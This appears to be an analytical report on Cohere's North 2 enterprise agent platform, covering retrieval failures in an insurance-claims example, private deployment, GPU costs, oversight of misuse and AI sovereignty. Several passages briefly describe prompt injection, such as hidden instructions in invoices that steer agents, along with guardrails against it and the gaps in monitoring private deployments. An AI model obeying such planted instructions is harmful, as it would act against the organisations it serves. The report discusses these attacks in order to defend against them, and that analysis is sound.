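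The insurer has to label each edition with the dates it applied and restrict the search to the one in force on the day of the damage. Deleting old editions would not solve the problem, because a customer may report in December that a pipe burst in June, before the new limit applied, and the agent would then need the 2024 edition.

A missed passage can do more harm. Suppose the house had been empty since September, as the customer mentioned when she first called. An amendment to the policy suspends "cover under Section 4" when a house is empty for more than 30 days. Section 4 covers burst pipes, but the amendment mentions neither pipes nor water. A large policy library may hold over a hundred passages about burst pipes from other products and years, enough to fill the list of candidates and leave the amendment out. The agent then recommends paying C$10,000 on a claim that the policy does not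 cover. Every citation in the answer is correct, so the adjuster has no reason to look for a missing clause.

*CAGE* (2026) addresses this kind of failure. Rerankers that judge each passage separately tend to rank linking passages low, so the paper proposes a method that also considers how the passages fit together. It tested two language models, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3, by giving them the top five passages for questions that required facts from several places. The strictest measure gave credit only for exactly correct answers, so one missing linking passage could reduce the score to zero. The proposed method scored highest on this measure in five of eight comparisons. The paper did not test Cohere's products. An insurer could reduce the risk without a new method by making the agent check every exclusion and amendment before it recommends a payment.

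Many companies report similar mistakes. Kerner cited a July 2026 VentureBeat survey in which 68% of companies had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent business information in the previous six months. The survey did not show how often agents made such errors, because a company with one bad answer in six months would count the same as one with a bad answer every day.

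### What North 2 added

Cohere rebuilt the harness in North 2 to complete longer tasks and bring in a person at the steps that need approval. North 2 also has features for organisations with many agents. Skills are pieces of logic that agents can reuse, so the insurer could write its payment calculation once for every claims agent. Libraries hold documents for the whole organisation and would be a sensible place to keep current policy wordings. But a mistake in a shared skill or library would affect every agent that uses it.

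Memory carries information from one session to the next. If the adjuster stops work on a claim on Friday, the agent can continue on Monday without the adjuster explaining it again. North had some memory before October, since Cohere tested it in May. Paul Teyssier, a vice-president at Cohere, told Kerner that information now lasts longer across sessions and agents, but gave no figure. Memory can also preserve mistakes. An agent that stored the old C$25,000 limit might use it again after the insurer corrects the library.

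Administrators can now see usage for each person and agent. They can limit how many requests and tokens (the small pieces of text suppliers use to measure usage) each person or group uses, and set a cap for the whole company. These limits matter more for agents than for chatbots because one request to an agent can trigger dozens of model calls. In another VentureBeat survey that Kerner cited, 21% of companies monitored spending on agents only after the fact and had no automatic way to stop it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also offer spending controls, each for its own platform.

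Guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, can now apply to individual agents. They check for personal information and for prompt injection, which is instructions to the agent hidden in a document or message. Separate settings are useful because a claims agent has to handle names and addresses that a marketing agent should probably never receive.

### Using another company's model

North 2 also runs models from other suppliers, and administrators can decide which teams use which models. Part of this predates October, since Cohere advertised support for any external language model when it launched Automations in July. Cohere's *Orchestrate agentic workflows with full control* says clients can choose a different model for each step. The insurer could have a cheap model sort incoming claims and a stronger one interpret the policy.

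A client that prefers Claude, for example, can have it write the answers and still use North's connectors, permissions and approval rules. This makes North easier for PwC to sell, because many PwC consultants are being trained to use Claude or already use ChatGPT. It also means that a new North customer may not use Command. Cohere does not publish North's prices, so outsiders cannot tell whether a client that brings its own model pays less.

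Changing the model still takes work. Another model may choose different tools or interpret the same clause differently, so the insurer should repeat its tests before putting the new one into production. If the model runs on its supplier's servers, North has to send the passages from the claim there, which could defeat the purpose of keeping North on the insurer's own machines.

Teyssier said the model, harness, search and embedding components are all interchangeable, but some are easier to replace than others. A new version of Rerank can work with the existing text immediately, while a new embedding model usually requires the client to index every document again because different models' vectors are not comparable. The two versions of Embed 5 are an exception because Cohere designed them to share an index. It recommends the more accurate version for documents and the faster one for questions.

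The insurer could change models, but leaving North would not be easy. PwC or someone else would have to rebuild many of the insurer's workflows, skills and approval rules on another platform.

### Tests of Cohere's search and agent products

The most useful independent evidence concerns Rerank. *PRISM* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested Rerank 4 Fast on a public collection of about 57,600 short financial passages. For each question, an OpenAI embedding model selected 1,000 candidates, and Cohere's model reordered them. The researchers scored the first ten results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top. If only one passage is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second and 0.29 when it ranks tenth. Reranking raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.626, slightly above the 0.620 that the researchers' full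 system reached with GPT-5.

Rerank did less well on long company filings, scoring 0.546 on a similar measure for the first five results, compared with 0.613 for a system in which GPT-5 ranked the passages. Rerank was most useful for reducing the number of passages given to GPT-5. When Ng and colleagues gave GPT-5 only Rerank's top 50 passages, the cost per question fell by about 35% with no detectable change in quality. These results support North's two-stage design, but they come from an older version of Rerank and from financial documents rather than insurance policies. They also don't cover Embed or Compass, since the embedding model was OpenAI's.

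Cohere's own figures for Rerank 5 are stronger. 李 reported that the more accurate version came first on 39 of 46 datasets. In one test, a search agent using Cohere's system answered 52% of questions correctly, compared with 39% using ordinary keyword search, and used up to 41% fewer tokens. The agent still got 48% of the questions wrong, but they may have been much harder than an adjuster's, so this result doesn't predict North's error rate at an insurer.

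There is much less evidence on North as a whole. In January 2025, Cohere said that North cut the time for tasks requiring company knowledge by more than a factor of five and was more accurate than competing products from Microsoft and Google, according to Maginative's *Cohere Launches North, a Secure AI Workspace for Enterprise Productivity*. The results are from Cohere's internal tests of a version that is now almost two years old.

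Cohere tested Command A+ inside North in May 2026. *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reported that the model improved on Cohere's previous reasoning model by 20% in answering questions from connected files and by 32% in analysing spreadsheets, but did not give the underlying scores. On questions that required information from an earlier session, the score rose from 39% to 54%. Another language model marked the answers, a common method that can reproduce the marking model's own mistakes. The memory result is a good reason for the insurer to have its agent look up the policy limit each time instead of relying on what it has stored.

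Cohere published no test results alongside North 2. Teyssier said that applications are harder to measure than models and that Cohere was working on data it could share. HiddenLayer (2026), an AI security company that works with Cohere, said it had assessed North against its own security standards before giving it to staff, but it released no scores. No independent test of the complete platform appears to be public, so PwC's clients will have to run their own. An insurer, for example, could test North on several hundred closed claims for which it already knows the right payment, including some with old policy editions and easily missed exclusions.

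## What private deployment protects and what it costs

PwC's clients can run North's language model on Cohere's machines, on rented machines or on their own. Private deployment means running the model and platform in an environment the client controls instead of on the supplier's shared service, which keeps the client's documents away from the supplier. However, the client becomes responsible for the hardware and for watching for misuse, and has fewer models to choose from.

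### Where the model can run

On the shared service, Cohere runs the machines, and many customers send requests to them. A dedicated instance, which Cohere sells as Model Vault, reserves capacity for one customer, but Cohere still runs it. In a private cloud, the customer rents machines from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft and installs the model in its own closed-off part of the provider's network. A customer can also install the model on its own machines and, in an air-gapped installation, cut them off from outside networks.

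The table below covers only the language model. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

| Option | Who holds the data | Who holds the weights | Who can see the logs | Who applies updates | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service | Cohere, usually for up to 30 days | Cohere | Authorised Cohere staff and contractors | Cohere | Cohere |
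| Dedicated instance | Cohere, by default only during processing | Cohere | Client and Cohere see usage; Cohere keeps no prompts by default | Cohere | Cohere |
| Private cloud | Client, on the provider's machines | Client | Client | Client | Client or cloud provider |
| Own machines | Client | Client | Client | Client | Client |
| Air-gapped | Client | Client | Client | Client, by carrying files in | Client |

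Cohere's *Deployment Options* also lists managed services such as Amazon Bedrock, where the cloud provider runs Cohere's model. According to its *Enterprise Data Commitments*, Cohere receives no prompts or answers from these services or from private deployments. It may receive usage data, such as how often people use the software, if the contract allows it. On the shared service, Cohere can keep prompts beyond 30 days if it suspects misuse or if a law or contract requires it. Customers can stop Cohere from training on their text by changing a setting.

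A dedicated instance is not fully separate. Cohere's *Standard Vault Overview* lists authentication and some underlying computing resources as shared. The model also has to process text in readable form, so the client relies on Cohere's promise not to keep that text.

Cohere's Encrypted Vault is harder to classify because Cohere runs it, but the text stays encrypted except inside sealed areas of the processors. The client can check which software is running before sending anything. Cohere promises in its *Encrypted Vault Overview* that neither it nor the cloud operator can read the text. It acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that this protection depends on Intel and NVIDIA hardware working correctly. The service could satisfy a client worried about leaks, but it would not satisfy one worried about losing access, because Cohere can still switch it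 off.

Cohere's *Model Vault with North* describes another option, in which North runs in the client's own network while Cohere runs the model. Each question and its selected passages then leave the client's network, as they would with another supplier's hosted model. A client that asks only where North runs could easily miss this.

### What the licence adds

Cohere's licence gives it rights over its software even when the software runs on the client's own machines. The *Client License Agreement*, last updated in July 2026, applies to software that clients get through a resale partner, so it would presumably cover PwC's clients if PwC resells North. Cohere can suspend a client that breaks the rules on use, audit it on ten days' notice and require usage reports. When the licence ends, the client has five days to delete the software.

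An air gap prevents Cohere from sending a shutdown command, but the agreement also lets Cohere build in measures against unauthorised use. An expiry date in the software, for example, would work without a connection. The client should ask whether North has one.

An insurer that fell out with Cohere would lose North, but it could download Command A+, Cohere's main language model, and go on using it. Cohere (2026) released the model under Apache 2.0, an open licence that permits commercial use and that Cohere cannot withdraw from people who already have a copy.

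Private deployment also doesn't protect a client from its own mistakes. An employee with too much access can read the same files wherever the model runs, and a hidden instruction in a contractor's invoice can still make an AI agent do the wrong thing. The licence makes the client solely responsible for securing its environment, so a client with weak security might be safer on Cohere's machines.

### How many GPUs Command A+ needs

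Command A+ is still Cohere's highest-scoring model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere*. It has 218 billion parameters and runs on GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. A rough estimate of the memory it needs is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for each request

The weights take up 436 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and less at lower precision. Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* (2026), the model's documentation, gives the minimum number of NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs needed to run it. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory and the newer B200 about 180 GB.

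| Precision | Memory for weights | H100s needed | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 4-bit | about 109 GB | 2 | 1 |

Six H100s could hold the 16-bit weights but would leave little working memory, and software usually splits a model across two, four or eight GPUs. Cohere Labs recommends the 4-bit version for most uses and reports negligible differences in quality among the three versions. The 109 GB figure for the 4-bit version is slightly too low because that version keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

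Command A+ is a mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters include 128 groups, called experts, and it uses only eight of them for each token, along with one that it always uses. Having only 25 billion parameters active at once makes the model faster, but does not reduce the memory needed for weights, because the next token may require different experts.

Working memory grows with the length of the text. For each token the model has read, each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, stores two sets of numbers. Assume 64 layers, 1,024 numbers in each set and two bytes per number. Each layer then needs 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token. In Command A+, only a quarter of the layers look back over the whole text, while the rest see a recent stretch, here assumed to be 4,096 tokens. A request of 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 English words, would take:

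- 16 layers × 20,000 tokens × 4,096 bytes = 1.3 GB
- 48 layers × 4,096 tokens × 4,096 bytes = 0.8 GB

The total is 2.1 GB, compared with 5.2 GB if every layer attended to the whole text. Two H100s have about 51 GB left after loading the 4-bit weights. If other software takes 11 GB of that, the GPUs can handle about 19 such requests at once, but only four at the model's maximum input of 128,000 tokens. Nineteen may be enough for several hundred employees who ask occasional questions, but may be too few for a smaller number of agents that work all day.

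The insurer would need more than two GPUs in production. North also uses Cohere's Embed and Rerank models. And with only one copy of Command A+, one broken GPU would stop all the agents. An ordinary server with eight H100s could hold three copies and leave two GPUs for Embed and Rerank.

Cohere's *Private deployments* says setup typically takes less than a day. That may be realistic for loading the models onto machines that are ready. Connecting the insurer's systems and testing the agents would take much longer. An air-gapped client also has to copy the software into a store inside its own network first.

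### Owning machines or paying per token

Most of the cost of an owned server is fixed, whereas a client that pays per token pays nothing when it isn't using the model. Owning is therefore cheaper only above a certain volume of use.

The following comparison is in US dollars, and all the server figures are assumptions. A server with eight H100s costs $300,000 and lasts five years, which is $60,000 a year. It draws 10 kilowatts continuously, including cooling, which costs about $9,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Space and maintenance at $31,000 a year and engineers' time at $100,000 bring the total to $200,000 a year.

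Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* lists the model as free on Cohere's own service, but a client that sends billions of tokens is unlikely to get that price. The comparison therefore uses two other token prices. The median for large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is $0.43 per million input tokens and $1.84 per million output tokens. Cohere's older Command A costs $2.50 and $10, according to Artificial Analysis' *Command Aの知能、性能、料金の分析*. If 90% of the tokens are input, because agents read far more than they write, the average price per million tokens is $0.57 at the open-weight median and $3.25 for Command A.

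| Use in a year | Owned server | Paying the median price | Paying Command A's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 5 billion tokens | $200,000 | $2,900 | $16,000 |
| Daily office use: 200 billion | $200,000 | $114,000 | $650,000 |
| Agents running day and night: 1 trillion | $200,000 | $571,000 | $3,250,000 |

The pilot assumes 500 employees who each make four requests of 10,000 tokens on each of 250 working days. Daily office use assumes 2,000 employees and 20 requests of 20,000 tokens each. The table also assumes that one server can keep up with a trillion tokens, and it leaves out discounts, a backup server and North's licence fee, which the client pays either way.

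The server breaks even at about 350 billion tokens a year against the median price, and at about 62 billion against Command A's price. Owning it is far too expensive for a pilot, at $40 per million tokens. But hardware cost may not be the deciding factor for a large client. The insurer in the earlier example paid C$1.4 million a year for 2,000 North licences, several times the cost of this server.

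Cohere makes a stronger case for owning servers. Its *The total cost of AI ownership* (2026) cites an analysis by the server maker Lenovo that put the cost of a million tokens at about $0.11 on owned H100s, $0.89 on rented cloud machines and $2.00 through a leading developer's service. Lenovo found that owning a server becomes cheaper than renting one at roughly four hours of use a day. Cohere points out that these are a vendor's figures for its own hardware and assume heavy, sustained use. If the $0.11 assumes use around the clock and nearly all the costs are fixed, a server that is busy for 40 hours a week would cost about $0.46 per million tokens, slightly below the $0.57 median price above.

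Unreliable forecasts make the decision harder. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises software buyers, reports that after a year in production, spending on tokens ran at two to five times the pilot forecast. A client that expects to use 100 billion tokens might therefore use between 200 billion and 500 billion, which could fall below or above the break-even point of 350 billion. The client could rent a dedicated instance first to avoid buying the wrong server, but Cohere charges for Model Vault by the hour, according to its *Release Notes*, so the client would still pay for idle time.

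### Weaker models on the client's own machines

A client can run a model independently of its developer only if the developer hands over the weights, and the developers of the strongest models don't. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* noted in May 2026 that Anthropic had not released the weights of any flagship model and that OpenAI had released only a handful of open models. The main alternatives are models from Cohere and the French company Mistral, and other open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek.

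Command A+ scores far below the leading models. In late November 2026, it scored 6 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The median for large open-weight models was 23, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, then the leader, scored 65 that month.

The index changes often, so scores from different dates are not comparable. Command A+ did not change, but its score fell from 37 points at its release in May to 13 in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+*. The score for Fable 5.2 may come from a slightly earlier version of the index than the score of 6. Even with the higher October score of 13, the gap would be more than 50 points.

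A client that has already decided to use its own machines may care more about the gap to other open-weight models. Command A+ was below the median for its size in both October and November, so the client could probably run a stronger model, which North 2 would accept. A smaller model might also be enough. At its release, Command A+ was roughly level with Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B, according to The Decoder's *Cohere open sources its strongest model yet*. The Gemma model has about 31 billion parameters, so its 16-bit weights take up 62 GB and fit on one H100.

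Defenders of Cohere's approach can reply that finding a clause in a policy and drafting a letter do not require the best model. The index partly measures skill in physics, which an adjuster does not need. Command A+ is also fast, taking 3.5 minutes per task on the index, compared with a median of 13.5 for similar models. Its tool use has improved too. The Decoder reported that it scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, up from 37% for its predecessor.

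The reply is reasonable for simple searches but less convincing for agents. The index also covers reasoning about professional documents and work in business software, which are close to what PwC's clients would use North for. Command A+ also has plenty of room to improve on Cohere's own tests. It scored 65% on questions about files connected to North, according to LLM Stats' *Cohere Agentic Question Answering*, and 45% on analysing spreadsheets, according to LLM Stats' *Cohere Data Analysis*. LLM Stats lists no other model on either test, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.2 would do much better or whether the questions are hard. An insurer could find out by including both models in its tests on closed claims, as long as it removes customers' details before sending anything to Anthropic.

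A client could keep medical and disability claims on its own machines and send less sensitive tasks to a stronger model elsewhere. It would then need reliable rules for deciding which text may leave its machines.

### What happens when Cohere cannot see how clients use its model

Cohere monitors use of its shared service and can review prompts when it detects possible misuse, but it cannot do this on a client's own machines. Keeping no logs on the shared service also weakens monitoring, so Cohere allows it only for business customers that make extra commitments about how they will use the models.

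*The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) makes clients responsible for monitoring private deployments. Cohere promised to watch for malicious prompts where it has "direct visibility" and to revoke access from accounts that abuse its systems. For private deployments, it promised to make sure customers understand their responsibility for "implementing appropriate monitoring controls". The framework does not set a minimum for those controls or describe how Cohere would check them.

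The client has the technical means to monitor for misuse itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that organisations configuring their own AI systems may also be able to monitor users and use classifiers, which flag harmful requests or answers. In some cases the client would do this better than Cohere. If an adjuster asks an AI agent for the bank details of 400 customers, the insurer can check whether her work involves any of them, while Cohere might see only an ordinary database query.

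A client that runs its own copy of a model sees only its own cases. Suppose a criminal sends invoices with the same hidden instruction to 40 insurers. A supplier that runs the model for all of them could notice the pattern and warn the others after the first attack. If each insurer runs its own copy, the first victim has to discover the problem and report it before Cohere can help anyone else. The usage reports that Cohere's licence requires would not replace such a warning, because they need not include confidential information from the client's prompts or answers.

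If the client itself misuses the model, outsiders may not notice. For example, a company could use it to rank job applicants in a discriminatory way, a harm that Cohere rates in its framework as highly likely and highly severe. Cohere could audit the company under its licence, but it would first need a reason to suspect something.

The framework rates deliberate misuse, such as writing malware, as unlikely in businesses because they usually control what employees do with company systems. That is plausible for an insurer, but not everyone who downloads Command A+ is under such controls. The 4-bit version alone was downloaded about 86,000 times in a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Cohere cannot monitor those users or take the model back, so it has to build safeguards into the model before release.

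Cohere considers a model ready for release if it is not significantly worse than earlier versions in performance or safety. This test can catch a model that has become easier to misuse, but it does not set an absolute level of safety, and a more capable agent may need stronger safeguards than its predecessor. Many other developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists these thresholds among the elements common to 12 companies' policies, including Cohere's. But Cohere argues in its framework that research on such dangers is too immature, and it concentrates on risks it can measure today. It made that argument in February 2025, when its models were much weaker.

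Fixes also take longer to reach private deployments. Cohere can correct a fault on its shared service for all customers at once. Under the partner licence, Cohere supplies an update, the partner delivers it and the client has to test it. The partner can refuse support to a client that is more than two updates behind. An air-gapped client also has to carry each update in, so it may run software with a known fault for weeks. But nobody else can suddenly change how its agents work.

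## What makes an AI supplier sovereign

Cohere calls itself a sovereign AI company. Being sovereign depends not only on the control it offers clients over their machines, but also on who owns Cohere and which governments can give it orders. The PwC announcement calls Cohere "the world's leading sovereign AI company", but that description is Cohere's own, and nobody has assessed it.

Cohere has a commercial reason to use the term "sovereign". In its October funding announcement, it cited a McKinsey projection that the sovereign AI market would reach $600 billion. McKinsey has been Cohere's partner since 2023, so both companies benefit when buyers worry about foreign suppliers.

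### Four meanings of sovereignty

Governments tend to use "sovereign" broadly. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) described efforts in countries such as Canada, France and Japan to combine home-grown models, local computing infrastructure, control of data and national priorities. A buyer needs narrower tests, because a product can pass one and fail the others.

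| Meaning | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data residency | The data stays on machines in the home country | A foreign company may run those machines |
| Operational control | The client can run the system without the supplier | The software gets old, or its licence ends |
| Home ownership | People or institutions at home control the supplier | The supplier may rent foreign machines, or its owners may sell |
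| Freedom from foreign legal orders | No foreign government can force anyone involved to hand over data or stop the service | The home government can still give orders |

An American cloud company's data centre in Montreal meets the residency test but not the other three. A Canadian bank that runs Google's open-weight Gemma model on its own machines has residency and operational control, even though an American company developed the model. A Canadian supplier with an office in New York passes the ownership test but may still have to obey American courts.

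The European Union may turn a similar list into law. According to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act sets out a framework for judging digital services by their data location, exposure to foreign laws, ownership and control, and software and hardware.

### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

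The US Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for a customer's emails on the ground that it stored them in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider of communications or remote computing services that is subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

If American investigators want files that a Canadian customer stores in Montreal with an American cloud company, they can get a warrant from a US court and serve it on the company in the United States. The company's staff can retrieve the files, so the company controls them and has to comply. No Canadian judge needs to approve the order, and if the court also requires secrecy, the customer may never find out.

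Under the Act, officials need a legal order to get data from foreign servers, and the company can challenge that order in court. The Act doesn't require a company to decrypt data, so stored files are fairly safe if the customer holds the only keys. Encryption helps less with AI, because a language model needs readable text while it works.

The Act can also apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States for US courts to have jurisdiction over them. Cohere has offices in San Francisco and New York, so a court might order it to hand over data from its shared service. But Cohere could not hand over prompts processed on a client's own machines, because it never receives them.

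A government can also order a supplier to stop providing a service. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve. A Canadian insurer that relied on Fable 5 would have suddenly lost access to it, even if all its data was in Canada.

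### The sales argument

The case for buying sovereign AI from Cohere has three premises:

1. Organisations that do sensitive work should not depend on a foreign power.
2. A home-owned supplier whose software runs on their own machines avoids that dependence.
3. Cohere is such a supplier.

The June order shows that depending on foreign suppliers is a risk, and this dependence is widespread. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

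Even so, the case for independence is convincing for only some of an organisation's work. A client that runs Cohere's model on its own machines has to pay for hardware and accept a much weaker model than the best American ones. That may be worthwhile for a court's sealed files or a system that cannot stop for a day, but an insurer could probably manage for a week without an agent that drafts letters.

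On the second premise, private deployment provides most of the protection. If US officials ordered Google to stop supplying Canadians, the bank running Gemma on its own machines would keep both its data and its model. Domestic ownership of the supplier matters more for later needs such as new versions, security fixes and technical support, which a foreign government can cut off. An old model gradually becomes less useful without them.

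Neither domestic ownership nor private deployment removes the dependence on American chips. Cohere specifies Nvidia GPUs for Command A+. GPUs a client already had would keep working under an export ban, but the client might be unable to replace or add to them. The client would probably have years to adjust, whereas users of the two Claude models had no notice.

The third premise, that Cohere is such a supplier, is only partly true. Cohere is based in Toronto, but in September Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) listed its headquarters as Toronto, San Francisco and Germany. Six weeks later, when Cohere announced the Canadian government's investment, it named only Toronto as its headquarters and listed San Francisco among its other offices. This change makes little legal difference because US courts could base their jurisdiction on the San Francisco office either way.

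Cohere's investors include Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the investment arms of AMD and Salesforce, all American, as well as Prosperity7 Ventures, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco. A minority shareholder might influence Cohere through a board seat or a veto over major decisions, but it cannot normally read customers' data, and its nationality does not by itself bring Cohere under its country's laws. Cohere does not appear to have published a breakdown of its shareholders' stakes and rights, so clients cannot check how much influence each investor has.

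Many clients also won't run North on their own machines. If a client installs it in a private cloud run by Amazon or Microsoft, US authorities can serve an order on the cloud company, regardless of Cohere's Canadian ownership.

The sales argument also leaves out PwC. PwC's national firms are legally separate, so a US order to the American firm should not automatically cover files held by PwC Canada. The separation is weaker if the firms share computer systems, because staff abroad may then be able to see a Canadian client's documents. PwC and Cohere have not said where consultants on North projects will keep client files. A client could require PwC to use staff in Canada and keep all project files on the client's machines.

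### Cohere's reply

Cohere and its backers define sovereignty as control and choice rather than self-sufficiency. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in September that nobody should have to choose between capable AI and control over their technology. Christian Müller, chief executive of Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Cohere's lead investor, said digital sovereignty was "not about going it alone". Ilhan Scheer works at Aleph Alpha, the German company that Cohere is taking over. In Channel Post MEA's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha Join Forces to Deliver Secure, Customizable AI Solutions*, he gave a narrower test, saying the combined company was for organisations that refuse to hand control of their AI to a single provider or jurisdiction.

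BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, answered doubts about where Cohere belongs by saying that it was founded in Canada, is based there and does research there. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, promised to work with European infrastructure and meet Europe's sovereignty requirements for European clients.

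This definition of sovereignty is reasonable, since no country outside the United States and China could easily build every part of an AI system. But it also helps Cohere's competitors. If sovereignty means that a client can run its AI without the supplier's permission, an American open-weight model on the client's own machines qualifies too. A definition that excluded models for being American would raise questions about Cohere's own American investors, offices and chips. Cohere's best claim is that it is a Canadian company that offers models, a platform and continuing support together, which is useful but much less than full independence.

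### The Aleph Alpha merger

On 24 April 2026 Cohere agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that develops language models for governments and businesses. The agreement valued the combined company at about US$20 billion, with roughly 90% going to Cohere's shareholders and 10% to Aleph Alpha's, according to Stan.

Both companies presented the deal as a partnership, but dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* called it a takeover in all but name. That is a fair description given the split, and because the company will be called Cohere and Gomez will remain chief executive.

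They signed the final agreement on 16 September. The merged company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees, of whom about 200 now work for Aleph Alpha. Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, will become chief operating officer, and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer. The merger still needed regulatory approval then, and no report of its completion seems to have appeared by early December.

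Cohere's existing shareholders get 90% of the merged company, but some of them are American or Saudi, so the Canadian share must be lower than 90%. Outsiders cannot tell how much lower. The Next Web overstated the Canadian share when it asked, in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*, whether a company with 90% Canadian ownership could count as European sovereign AI.

Germany is buying a stake in Cohere for a symbolic €1. In return, it will receive "specific governance guarantees that safeguard the goal of digital sovereignty", a spokesman for its digital ministry said in NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Cohere will commit to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany. The ministry has not published the guarantees, so it is unclear whether Germany could, for example, block a sale of the company.

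Germany is also considering a larger investment in Cohere. The money could come from a secret €4 billion budget item for government shareholdings, according to a Spiegel report cited in *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*. The government plans to be an important early customer and to favour sovereign AI in public purchasing, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

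### The October funding round

Cohere announced the first part of a new funding round on 29 October. It is seeking up to C$7 billion, which would value the company at C$35.7 billion including the new money. Cohere would not disclose how much investors had committed, although Chadwick said it was "most of it" (Dina, 2026, *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E*).

The lead investor is Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland. In April it promised €500 million (about US$600 million) in what Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) called "structured financing". The term can cover loans or shares with special rights, and the companies did not say which they meant. Schwarz is also a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha and owns STACKIT, the cloud service on which Cohere plans to offer AI to European clients. It could earn money from Cohere's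 customers as well as from its shares.

Canada may invest more than Schwarz. It agreed to put in up to C$1.6 billion through the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company that manages government assets. BetaKit reported that Canada will pay in stages as Cohere reaches certain milestones. Solomon said that "jobs and revenue targets are key", but would not disclose the commercial terms. The main public commitments are:

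- Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada.
- It will create more than 1,000 jobs in the country by 2030.
- It will invest C$1.7 billion in Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030, through its own data centres and partnerships.

Canada had already awarded Cohere up to C$240 million in 2024 for a data centre.

These investments would not give either government control through its shares. If the round raises the full C$7 billion, the valuation covers the merged company and all the new investors receive ordinary shares at the same price, Canada would own about 4.5%. Schwarz would get about 2.4% for its US$600 million, plus whatever it receives for its Aleph Alpha shares. Cohere's current shareholders would hold about 72% before counting any new shares they buy. Canada's and Germany's influence will therefore depend mainly on contract terms, which neither has published.

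### When a government is owner, customer and rule-maker

Canada is already a Cohere customer. Its innovation department pays for North, and its signals intelligence agency has a contract with the company. Canada also writes the privacy, AI and public purchasing rules that Cohere and its competitors must follow. As an investor, it will now benefit when Cohere's value rises.

The revenue targets could make this conflict worse. When a department buys North, Cohere's revenue rises, which could help trigger the next government payment. The innovation department's contract, worth just under C$1 million, is too small to matter much. But if 300,000 federal employees used North at the earlier estimate of C$700 per person per year, Cohere would receive C$210 million a year. Canada could reduce the problem by excluding its own purchases from the revenue targets, and it should publish enough of the terms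 for outsiders to check.

Competitors may also doubt they will get a fair chance at government contracts. A strict decision by a regulator could lower the value of a public investment, and a minister who has praised Cohere as a national success might find it awkward to cancel a failed project. Officials will therefore have a new reason to favour Cohere, though this does not mean they will act improperly.

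Prime Minister Mark Carney defended the stake as an investment in choice and security, and said the government was investing on a "commercial basis". State ownership has advantages for a client worried about foreign control, because it could give Canada earlier warning of a foreign takeover and more influence over Cohere's response. Holding the shares through a separate corporation also partly separates the investment from the departments that buy software.

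The stake has a different effect for clients outside Canada. A Japanese ministry that chose Cohere to avoid depending on a foreign power would have a supplier partly owned by the Canadian government. The ministry might trust Canada more than the United States, but it would still be relying on an ally. PwC would have to explain this to clients if it took the alliance to other countries.

### The Dutch decision on Solvinity

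In May 2026 the Dutch investment screening bureau blocked the American IT services company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity for €100 million, as Stan reported. Solvinity is the Dutch cloud provider that runs the country's digital identity system. The bureau objected to American ownership of such a provider.

Even if the same staff had kept running the same machines in the same country after the purchase, US courts would have had jurisdiction over Solvinity's new parent company and could have ordered it to hand over data that it controlled through Solvinity. The Dutch decision is therefore a precedent for treating ownership as a risk even when the data stays in the country.

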